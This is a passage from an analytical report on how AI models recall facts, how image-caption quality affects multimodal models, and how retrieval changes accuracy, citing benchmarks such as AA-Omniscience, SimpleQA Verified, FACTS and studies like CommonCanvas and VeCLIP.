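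False facts in a model's own thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer in this way. On the first set of questions, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in its thinking was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy on the first set from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the team checked those facts by web search, and a product with web search could look up the answer directly.

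Developers may be able to improve recall without buying more text. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models that already reason before answering and found that, by default, they do not recall facts as well as they could. Telling them to think step by step, which they do not need for mathematics, improved their answers to trivia questions, as did further training that rewarded right answers. However, reasoning takes time and computing, and the leading models in Calderon's test could recall 10–20% of facts only by reasoning first.

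### Reciting a text

Publishers and authors who sue AI companies often show that a model can reproduce their work word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much text 14 open models could reproduce from 200 books in Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training.

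They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They treated a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reach only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

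Recitation on this scale is strong evidence that the models stored the text, but Cooper's team did not ask them questions about the books. As the fixed biographies showed, a model can complete a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. Llama can presumably answer questions about Harry Potter because many web pages discuss him in different words. A company report that nobody else has discussed has no such pages to supplement it. If a publisher gets a model to recite one of its articles, that shows the model contains the text, but not whether users can get the facts out of it.

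Models also often get a fact right without being able to reproduce any article that reported it, so a model's failure to recite an article does not prove that the article was useless for training.

### What models do when recall fails

A model that cannot recall a fact may abstain or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions in fields such as business, law and health. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model does not get right:

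hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In the autumn of 2026, two Google models had the lowest rates, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Neither answered the most questions correctly. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that measure and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

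The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Carbon would be safer for a user who cannot check the answers, although Fable 5.1 would give more right answers to a user who checks everything.

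A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The rate can also fall without a large gain in knowledge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. The September figures are not directly comparable with the current ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy.

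Storing well-known facts does not guarantee a good result on this test either. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of Calderon's Wikipedia facts. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it led the first version of the test with a net score of just 13, and that only four of the 40 models scored above zero.

Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measurements. OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Neither figure is comparable with the 51% that Artificial Analysis found. The denominator alone can make a large difference. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, 5% wrongly and declines the rest has a rate of 5% if we count all questions, but 50% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

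The summary score can also hide guessing. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, uses the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. The table gives results for four of the 13 models that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested in *SimpleQA Verified*, with the share of wrong answers calculated from their figures.

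| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |

GPT-4o ranks above Claude Opus 4, although GPT-4o gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the hallucination rate here would be about 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 20% for Claude Opus 4. As the theory of grading predicts, a developer who wanted to rank high here would have had little reason to teach a model to abstain.

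The benchmark is also a poor measure of a licence's value. Haas and colleagues drew its questions from OpenAI's larger SimpleQA and removed those whose sources were on websites that restrict AI crawlers. That step cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855. They note that only a few websites may contain the answers to such obscure questions, so the removed questions probably included many of the facts for which a developer would most need a publisher's permission.

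## Images and captions: when accurate pictures come with the wrong words

Developers also license photographs, and a model learns what they show largely from the text that accompanies them. News captions give names, places and dates, most of which nobody could work out from the image, but leave out much of what the image shows. One remedy is to have another model describe each picture. The new descriptions usually match the picture better but tend to omit the names, places and dates, which account for much of the value of a news agency's captions.

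### Learning from a picture and its caption

OpenAI's CLIP, on which many later systems build, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their captions. Its weights then shift to make each image's list more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VeCLIP*, give the contrastive loss in a form that, for image i, comes to

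loss = −ln [exp(s(i, i)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, N)))]

where s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, divided by an adjustable number called the temperature. CLIP also computes the loss from each caption's side and averages the two.

*CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes a web photograph of Justin Timberlake performing, with a caption that names him, the 2017 Pilgrimage Music Festival, the date and the town of Franklin, Tennessee. Suppose the other two captions in the batch are "Two birds sitting on a tree branch" and "112 Lafayette Dr.", which belongs to a picture of a house. If the photograph scores 4 with its own caption, 2 with the birds and 1 with the address, a softmax gives its own caption a share of 84%, and the loss is 0.17. If its own caption scores only 2, the share falls to 42% and the loss rises to 0.86.

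The model can get a low loss on this batch just by connecting a stage with the word "performs", without knowing who is singing. Real batches are much larger (32,768 pairs in the biggest experiments by Lai and colleagues), so they probably contain other concerts. The singer's name then helps the model pick out the right caption. The date helps much less, because a photo taken on 23 September looks like one taken on 22 September.

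Models that write captions or answer questions about images usually learn differently, by predicting the caption one token at a time, as in text pretraining, but with the image as part of the input. The model's loss rises when it fails to predict the date of a concert, even though nothing in the picture reveals it. After training on many such captions, the model has learned that captions for concert photographs give a date and a town, and it can supply plausible ones for a photograph it has never seen. Image generators learn the reverse task of producing the picture from the caption.

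These systems often share parts. The question-answering model LLaVA uses CLIP's image network, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 uses the text network of an open version of CLIP. A poor set of captions can therefore affect models whose developers never trained on it.

### True text that does not describe the picture

Some captions have nothing to do with the image, such as a web address or a placeholder typed to fill an empty field.

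In news and stock photography, the text is more often true of an event but describes something the picture doesn't show. One example from Lai and colleagues is a photograph of an estate agent's sign paired with the text "More than one million Australian households are already in mortgage stress." Even if the figure was right and a developer had licensed both the photograph and the text, the pair could still lead a model to associate for-sale signs with debt. If many publishers illustrate stories about debt with such signs, a model asked to describe an ordinary house sale might mention financial trouble, even though neither the photographer nor the editor made a mistake.

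A caption can also omit things that are visible in the image. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture of a bird on a branch captioned "Western Kingbird". The caption is correct and more informative than most, but it doesn't mention the branch or the bird's yellow feathers. Contrastive training can turn this omission into an error. If another picture in the batch is captioned "a yellow bird on a branch", the loss trains the model not to match that caption to the kingbird picture, although it describes that picture accurately too.

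### How often pictures and text disagree

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often images and captions were mismatched in five widely used training datasets. The researchers started with 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, that appear in 27 standard tests. They searched each caption for words naming these concepts and used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to look for the concepts in the image. They counted a pair as misaligned if no concept turned up in both.

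| Collection | Misaligned pairs | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | 5.4 million | 36.5% |
| CC-12M (Conceptual 12M) | 2.1 million | 17.3% |
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions) | 0.6 million | 16.8% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 23.1 million | 14.3% |
| LAION-400M | 22.0 million | 5.3% |

YFCC-15M, the collection with the clearest permission, has the highest share of misaligned pairs. Its pictures were posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on stated conditions, but a photographer who grants a licence has no particular reason to describe the photograph too. LAION-400M was collected from the open web without asking anyone's permission. Its makers discarded every pair that CLIP scored below a set level of similarity, which probably explains why so few misaligned pairs remain.

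These figures are a rough guide. The method counts a pair as aligned if the picture and caption share at least one concept, so it can detect captions unrelated to the picture but cannot check names or dates. A picture of a man in a hat with the caption "man in a hat, Paris, 1998" passes even if it was taken in London in 2005. A correct caption that gives only an address may fail, and the tagging model also makes mistakes.

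### Rare subjects and unusual combinations

Udandarao and colleagues also compared how many matching image-caption pairs each concept had with how well 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators performed on it. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, the same pattern as for facts in text. The relationship held after the team removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images, and for models trained entirely on synthetic pictures.

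The main measure for the image generators was an automatic score of how attractive their pictures were. Scores for how well a picture matched its prompt followed a similar trend, but a high score on either measure doesn't show that a picture is factually correct.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The team built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising 1,000 kinds of object, though the gap was smaller for the largest models. Three image generators also did poorly. They drew the wrong bird for "Chuck-will's-widow" and seemed unable to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Newer generators may do better on these subjects.

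As with text, another general collection would probably not fill such gaps. Concepts that were rare in one of the collections also tended to be rare in the others (correlations between collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97), even though their makers gathered and cleaned them differently. A specialist archive of birds or musical instruments would be more useful.

Two later studies examined pictures that combine several subjects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of objects that had each appeared in the training collection, but never in that combination. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as well with these as with familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in the training collection predicted its success.

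If one object appears in a million training pairs and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000. Multiplying either count by ten raises the mean to about 31,600, but a buyer would need nine million more pictures of the common object to do this and only 900 more of the rare one.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter. They measured how strongly two concepts go together by their pointwise mutual information,

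PMI = ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

where p(a) is the share of captions that mention a, and p(a, b) the share that mention both. If 1% of captions mention a broom and 1% a witch, we would expect 0.01% to mention both by chance. If 0.1% do, the PMI is ln 10, or 2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies ensures that a pair does not score low just because its members are rare.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object for CLIP to name and at least one other object. They compared CLIP's accuracy across pictures using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than their separate frequencies would predict. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Because generated pictures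 might depict unusual combinations poorly, Qu and Xie also pasted small images of other objects onto real photographs, and found a gap of 10 points. Further training on such edited photographs cut that gap to one point but did not help with the generated pictures.

The two results partly conflict, but they come from different tests. Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether the right picture was among CLIP's first ten choices, and any one object in a caption can help with that. Qu and Xie asked CLIP to name one object while another was present as a distraction. A model that has often seen three objects in pairs may also never have seen all three together, a case that Wiedemer and colleagues leave for later work.

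Qu and Xie also found the effect in question answering. When they tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, PMI correlated with accuracy at 0.70 and 0.62 on two standard sets of questions about images. The model also tended to answer "Yes" when a question mentioned things that often go together, whether or not that was correct. A model could learn the same habit from an archive with perfect captions. If nearly every licensed picture of a finance minister also shows a flag, the model may report a flag in a picture without one.

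### Throwing out bad pairs

The simplest repair is to remove pairs whose text and image do not match. To show the harm such pairs do, Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, replaced a growing share of the captions in CC-3M with captions from other, randomly chosen pictures. A standard captioning model became much worse as the share increased. Filtering by CLIP's similarity score reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

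Filtering also removes some informative captions, because CLIP scores them below the usual threshold. In tests, captioning improved as the similarity threshold rose to 0.3, then got worse at 0.35, when almost nothing was left to train on. Filtering could remove especially many captions about rare subjects, because CLIP may give a low score to a correct name that seldom appeared in its training data.

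Kang and colleagues propose keeping every pair and sorting the pairs into eight levels by the similarity between picture and caption. During training, they give the model each picture along with its level. Afterwards, they ask it for captions of the highest level. The model learns from the poor pairs without imitating their style, and it describes pictures better than a model trained on filtered data. The levels resemble the source markers in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which let a model distinguish useful text from junk.

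### Writing new captions

Recaptioning keeps the picture and replaces its caption. BLIP, an early system, used one model to write captions and another to filter them. Kang and colleagues point out that BLIP still needed a smaller set of captions written by people to train both models.

A language model that sees only the original text cannot add details from the picture. When asked to improve "112 Lafayette Dr.", it produced "112 Lafayette Drive". Lai and colleagues therefore had LLaVA describe each picture in fewer than 20 words and a second model merge the description with the original text. The merged caption for the house kept the address and added a white roof and a front porch. For another picture, whose original text gave a statistic about mortgage stress, the merged caption describes an estate agent's sign in a residential street. It describes the picture better but omits the statistic.

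During training, the team randomly alternated between the original text and the merged caption. With 12 million pairs, this improved CLIP's ability to match pictures and captions by up to 25.2%.

Li and colleagues recaptioned images on a much larger scale, but without merging the old and new captions. Their captioning model described 1.3 billion web images from the picture alone, and the new captions were on average almost five times as long as the originals. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated the fluency and accuracy of a sample at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the originals. In one case, the captioning model replaced "Western Kingbird" with a description of a small, grey and yellow bird with a black beak.

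They then trained CLIP models on different mixtures of old and new captions. The table shows how often each model correctly named the object in an ImageNet picture, and how often its first choice was right when matching pictures and captions from COCO, a collection with human-written captions.

| Captions used in training | Naming the object | Finding the caption for a picture | Finding the picture for a caption |
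|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% original, 90% new | 58.4% | 60.9% | 40.5% |
| 50% original, 50% new | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| 80% original, 20% new | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| Original only | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |
| Both joined in one caption | 43.3% | 57.8% | 35.6% |

A mixture of original and new captions was best for matching. For naming objects, the original captions were almost twice as good as the new ones, and including even 10% of them made a large difference. One likely reason is that ImageNet's labels include specific names, such as dog breeds and fish species, while the new captions often describe only appearance.

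Lost names can't be the whole explanation, though. When the team joined the two captions, the names remained, but accuracy reached only 43.3%. The test uses short labels, and a model trained only on long descriptions may handle short text badly. The experiment therefore shows that replacing all the original captions is harmful, but not how much of the harm comes from missing facts.

Model-written captions also contain new errors. *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption that miscounts the buses in a street, a mistake that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to correct. In the paper's method, an image generator draws a picture from the caption, then GPT-4o compares it with the original image and revises the caption where the two differ. On CapsBench, which checks captions against questions about the image, two rounds of revision raised accuracy from 42.0% to 59.0% for captions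 by the open model Qwen2-VL and from 29.5% to 53.1% for captions by LLaVA-1.5. On part of the test, a single round scored 54.1%, compared with 51.0% for human editors.

Even after repair, the captions failed on about two questions in five. Some of those failures are omissions, which are less serious than false statements. Drawing a new picture from the caption also cannot reveal every kind of missing information. For example, if a caption leaves out the date of a concert, the new picture will look no different.

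Random errors in captions might partly cancel out over many examples, but a captioning model may repeat the same mistake whenever a particular object or feature appears in an image. *Symbal* (2026) defines the task of finding errors that recur with a particular visual cue across thousands of captions. Such errors deserve priority if image models behave like the small language models Krestnikov trained on mathematics, which learned to ignore scattered errors more easily than a consistent false rule.

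### How names disappear

Captions were losing names before anyone used models to write them on a large scale. The makers of Conceptual Captions took text from the web and replaced specific details with general terms. In their version, the Timberlake caption reads "pop artist performs at the festival in a city." *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and text, lists removing personally identifiable information as one purpose of this cleaning. Yu and colleagues add that generic captions make it easier to train a captioning model.

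The resulting captions are still true, but a model trained on them learns to describe the world in general terms. BLIP, which was trained on data of this kind, then captioned 600 million web images for a collection called LAION-COCO. A developer who trains on LAION-COCO gets pictures of real people and events with captions that leave out most of the names, although the original web text often included them.

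Yu and colleagues compared three sets of captions for the same pictures: the original web text, BLIP's captions, and a fusion of both. They told ChatGPT to merge a million pairs of captions, keeping the real-world details of the original and the clean sentence structure of BLIP's version. They then trained a smaller model to merge about 120 million more. The table gives results for models trained on 100 million image-caption pairs. The first row is a score for similarity to descriptions that people wrote for COCO, and the others are percentages of correct answers on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images.

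| Test | Web text | BLIP captions | Fused captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures (COCO) | 85.5 | 96.9 | 115.7 |
| SEED-Bench, all questions | 48.7% | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| – counting objects | 44.6% | 35.7% | 46.3% |
| – visual reasoning | 48.6% | 35.0% | 47.1% |
| – reading text in the image | 34.1% | 12.9% | 20.0% |

BLIP's captions do better than web text in the first row, but COCO's descriptions are themselves generic, so a model doesn't score higher there for naming anyone. Web text does better on SEED-Bench, most clearly on reading words in an image, where even the fused captions did much worse. This could matter for a licensed archive with many charts, posters or scanned pages.

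BLIP's captions also became less useful with more training. The model trained on them scored 102.5 on COCO after 10 million image-text pairs but only 96.9 after 100 million, while the score of the model trained on web text rose from 75.1 to 85.5. A small trial could therefore have led to the wrong choice.

### Recognising someone and knowing about them

The model trained on BLIP's captions could not identify celebrities, say who wrote a book, or give the location of an event from a photograph, while models trained on web text or fused captions could. Yu and colleagues show this with a handful of examples and do not report a score, so the size of the difference is unknown.

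The experiment still gives some evidence about the cause, because all the models used the same image network and the same language model, Llama 2, and training changed only the part that passes information from one to the other. Any information Llama 2 had about Justin Timberlake was therefore still in its weights, but the system no longer used it when shown his picture. Either the connecting part had not learned to pass on who was in the picture, or it made the system answer in general terms even when it could have given the name. Asking the model directly for the name would help distinguish these explanations.

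A question about a photograph adds a step at which a model can fail. To give the birth date of a singer in a picture, the model has to recognise the singer and then recall the date. If it recognises 60% of the people in a set of photographs, and can recall 80% of their birth dates when given everyone's name, it will answer about 48% of the questions correctly from the photographs, assuming the two abilities are unrelated. In practice they are probably related, since famous people appear often in both pictures and text.

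The first step depends on pictures that come with names, so licensed articles can help only with the second. A developer who licenses a photo archive and discards its captions would lose much of the archive's usefulness for the first step. It would be better to keep the original captions and add descriptions of what is visible, as Lai and colleagues and Yu and colleagues do in different ways.

### A generator trained on openly licensed photographs

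In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested whether Creative Commons pictures are enough to train a good image generator. They collected about 70 million pictures from Flickr, leaving out those whose licences forbid altered versions. About 25 million of the pictures they collected also allow commercial use.

The team found it easier to get permission to use pictures than to get captions for them. Only about 31% of the pictures came with any text, often just a title or a web address. The team used BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, to caption all of them. For a picture of Snoopy, it produced "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". An image generator that learns from this caption can draw a dog that fits the words but does not look like Snoopy. The team compare the process to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it to one another.

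BLIP-2 had been trained on LAION-400M, and the generators also used a text network trained on LAION captions. The pictures in *CommonCanvas* were openly licensed, but the system learned which words go with which pictures largely from the unlicensed web. Other open collections with model-written captions, such as the 12.4 million public-domain images described in Open Future's *PD12M* (2024), raise the same question about where the captioning model learned to match words to pictures.

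People preferred the two smaller CommonCanvas models to Stable Diffusion 2 in 37% and 38% of cases. They showed no statistically significant preference between Stable Diffusion 2 and a larger CommonCanvas model. This is a good result for a model trained on less than 3% as many pictures as Stable Diffusion 2, which learned from a web collection, though the larger CommonCanvas model also had a bigger network.

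The CommonCanvas models were weaker on faces, paintings and general photography, and worse at drawing specific people such as Bill Gates and Barack Obama. The captions seem to be part of the reason. When Gokaslan and colleagues kept LAION's pictures and replaced their text with BLIP-2 captions, the quality of the generated images fell significantly on prompts taken from web captions, but not on prompts that people had written for COCO. The Flickr pictures were also about a decade old, which may have contributed.

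This weakness is a fault for some uses of the generator but not for others. Gokaslan and colleagues note that being unable to draw celebrities may be desirable for privacy, and a model that hasn't learned what Snoopy looks like is also less likely to copy the character. But a publisher who wants an accurate picture of a historical figure needs a model trained on the information that the captions left out.

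The standard tests would not reveal most factual errors in such a picture. The automatic measures in this study either compare the overall statistics of generated and real images or use CLIP to estimate how well a picture fits its prompt. A sharp, attractive picture of the wrong bird could score well on both, particularly if CLIP's training data included few pictures of the right one.

### Historical errors in Adobe Firefly

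Adobe advertised its image generator Firefly as safe for commercial use because it had trained the model mainly on licensed images from Adobe Stock, along with openly licensed and public-domain pictures. In March 2024, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany and put Black men and women among the delegates to the American constitutional convention of 1787. Google had trained its model on very different pictures, but it had withdrawn a similar feature from Gemini a month earlier after the feature made the same kind of mistake.

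Albergotti attributes the errors to the designers' efforts to avoid stereotypes. Companies can add hidden instructions to a user's request, such as asking for people of various ethnicities, which makes sense for a picture of a doctor but not for one of German soldiers in 1945. If that explanation is right, better captions would not have prevented the errors, because the errors arose after the model had learned from its training pictures. Albergotti's report does not show what Firefly would have drawn without such measures, so gaps in the stock library may also have contributed.

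Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and that the pictures were "inadvertently off base". Stock libraries serve advertisers and designers, who usually need a convincing picture of a type of scene rather than a record of a particular one. The licence guaranteed that customers could use the pictures without worrying about copyright, but Adobe did not claim it guaranteed historical accuracy.

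A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that the training data also included AI-generated pictures, some from competing generators. Such a picture can have a valid licence and a caption that matches it. If the caption says "German soldiers in 1945" and the generator got the uniforms wrong, a model trained on the picture will learn the wrong uniforms, and checking whether the picture and caption match won't catch the error.

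## Retrieval benchmarks: how much supplying the source at question time helps

In recent tests on facts that models could not have learned in training, letting them search for sources raised accuracy by roughly 25 to 40 percentage points. But models still make mistakes when given the right document, and poor search results can make their answers worse.

### From the index to the citation

The table follows the question of what profit AFP made in 2023 through a typical retrieval system.

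| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Software cuts each document into passages | The profit ends up in one passage and the year in another |
| Index | It stores the passages in a searchable form | The index lacks the article, or garbles a table of results |
| Search | It turns the question into a query and collects possible passages | The query says "AFP" but the article says "Agence France-Presse" |
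| Rank | It orders the passages and keeps the best few | Articles about AFP's 2022 results push out the right one |
| Read | The model processes the selected text | It reads only a short extract, or takes the state's 113.3 million for the profit |
| Answer | The model writes a reply | It gives a figure from memory, or guesses when the text has none |
| Cite | The model or other software adds a link | The link leads to a page that does not support the figure |

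A simple system goes through these steps once. A search agent, such as a chatbot with web search, writes its own queries and chooses which results to open. It can try again after a failed search, but also stop too early.

### When to multiply success rates

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, and 95% of those correct answers have the right link. The system gives a correct answer with the right link for only 81.2% of questions (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), although each step looks reliable on its own.

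Multiplying the three rates is valid here because each counts only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. It would not be valid if the rates came from separate tests, since a model might read well in general but badly on the passages this search engine finds. If each rate instead covered all the questions, the share that passed every step could range from 80%, if no question failed more than one step, to 90%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

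Multiplying the rates also counts every failed search as a failed answer. That makes sense for a service that promises a source for every statement, but it underestimates how often the answers are true. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models were right 35–62% of the time when the retrieved text was inadequate. If the model in the example is right after 40% of failed searches, it answers 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 89.5%, of questions correctly. About eight of those 89.5 percentage points come from answers that are true but lack the right source.

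### The same questions with and without search

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any developer had reported for the models tested. For example, athletes had joined new clubs, companies had published new revenue figures, and drug labels had new clauses. The models judged whether claims about these facts were accurate, first from memory and then with search. For each fact, every model got the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current answer.

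| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 77.2% |

From memory, the models did about as well as a coin toss. The percentages leave out abstentions, which were more common without search, so they understate how much search helped. GLM-5.3-Flash gave 104 correct verdicts from memory and 361 with search.

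*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests facts that are both obscure and recent. Its 335 questions each depend on something published in the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw, and exclude events that made world news. None of the 11 models reached 2% from memory. With search, they averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 did best. People searching the web solved 31%. The large gains fit what Kandpal's and Mallen's teams found with older models: retrieval helps most with facts that are rare in training text.

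Tools help less when a model already knows some of the answers. On BrowseComp, an older set of difficult search questions, models had four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 20.4% to 69.8%.

How much search helps also depends heavily on the tool. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's web search. With Tavily and DuckDuckGo, it scored lower than without search, at 41.0% and 36.1%. Poor search results may have led it away from answers it would otherwise have got right. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, improved with all three tools.

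### Does the retrieved text contain the answer?

When a system gives a wrong answer, the search may have returned too little or the model may have misused what it returned. To separate these cases, Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

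The supported answer does not have to be true. An article that misprints AFP's profit as 11 million euros would still be sufficient. This helps diagnosis by separating errors in the source from errors in the search. It also lets a system check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, so the team used it to label three larger sets of questions. One of these was Musique, whose questions require several linked facts. There, the context was insufficient 55.4% of the time.

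A model should abstain when neither the context nor its own knowledge is enough to answer a question. Adding retrieved text made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is welcome, since the models could now answer more questions. But they often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient, and even with sufficient context they were usually more likely to answer wrongly than to abstain. An article about AFP that omits its profit could make a model more likely to guess the figure.

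Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would discard the 35–62% that are right. Some of those are lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model adds a missing fact from memory. The team got better results by using both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. For the same number of answers, up to 10% more were correct in some tests, but there was little or no difference in others.

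### Errors that remain when the document is supplied

FACTS Grounding involves no search. The model is given a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must summarise the text, rewrite it or answer questions about it without using outside knowledge. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the benchmark with 1,719 examples. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) changed the scoring and added separate tests of memory, search and images.

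| Model | Document supplied | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |

The three columns use different questions, so the difference between any two does not measure how much search helps. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search test with 85.56% and the memory test with 78.93%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

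The best score with the document supplied is only 74.2%, partly because the answers are long and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each answer contained 20 claims, and each claim had a 98.5% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 74% of answers would pass. An answer also fails if it is too vague to satisfy the request.

The scoring is also imprecise. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, act as judges. On 320 answers that people had also checked, Gemini rejected 17% of the supported answers and GPT-5 rejected 27%. The published figures imply that Gemini also accepted about half of the unsupported answers and GPT-5 about a third. At those rates, a model whose answers were always supported by its document would score only about 78%. The leading models may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear, and small differences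 between them mean little.

Real searches return irrelevant documents along with the right one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* reports a controlled test in which accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 62.5% as the number of distracting documents rose from 5 to 20. The position of the right document made no clear difference either. If these results are typical, the main difficulty was working out the answer from the documents, and supplying fewer would not have helped much.

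### Answering from an extract

Web search usually shows a model a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets, before the model opens any page. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it used its own web search. In August 2026, they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, a job Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

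The source was reliable and had presumably been correct when PayPal published it, so a system that searches a news archive has to account for the articles' dates.

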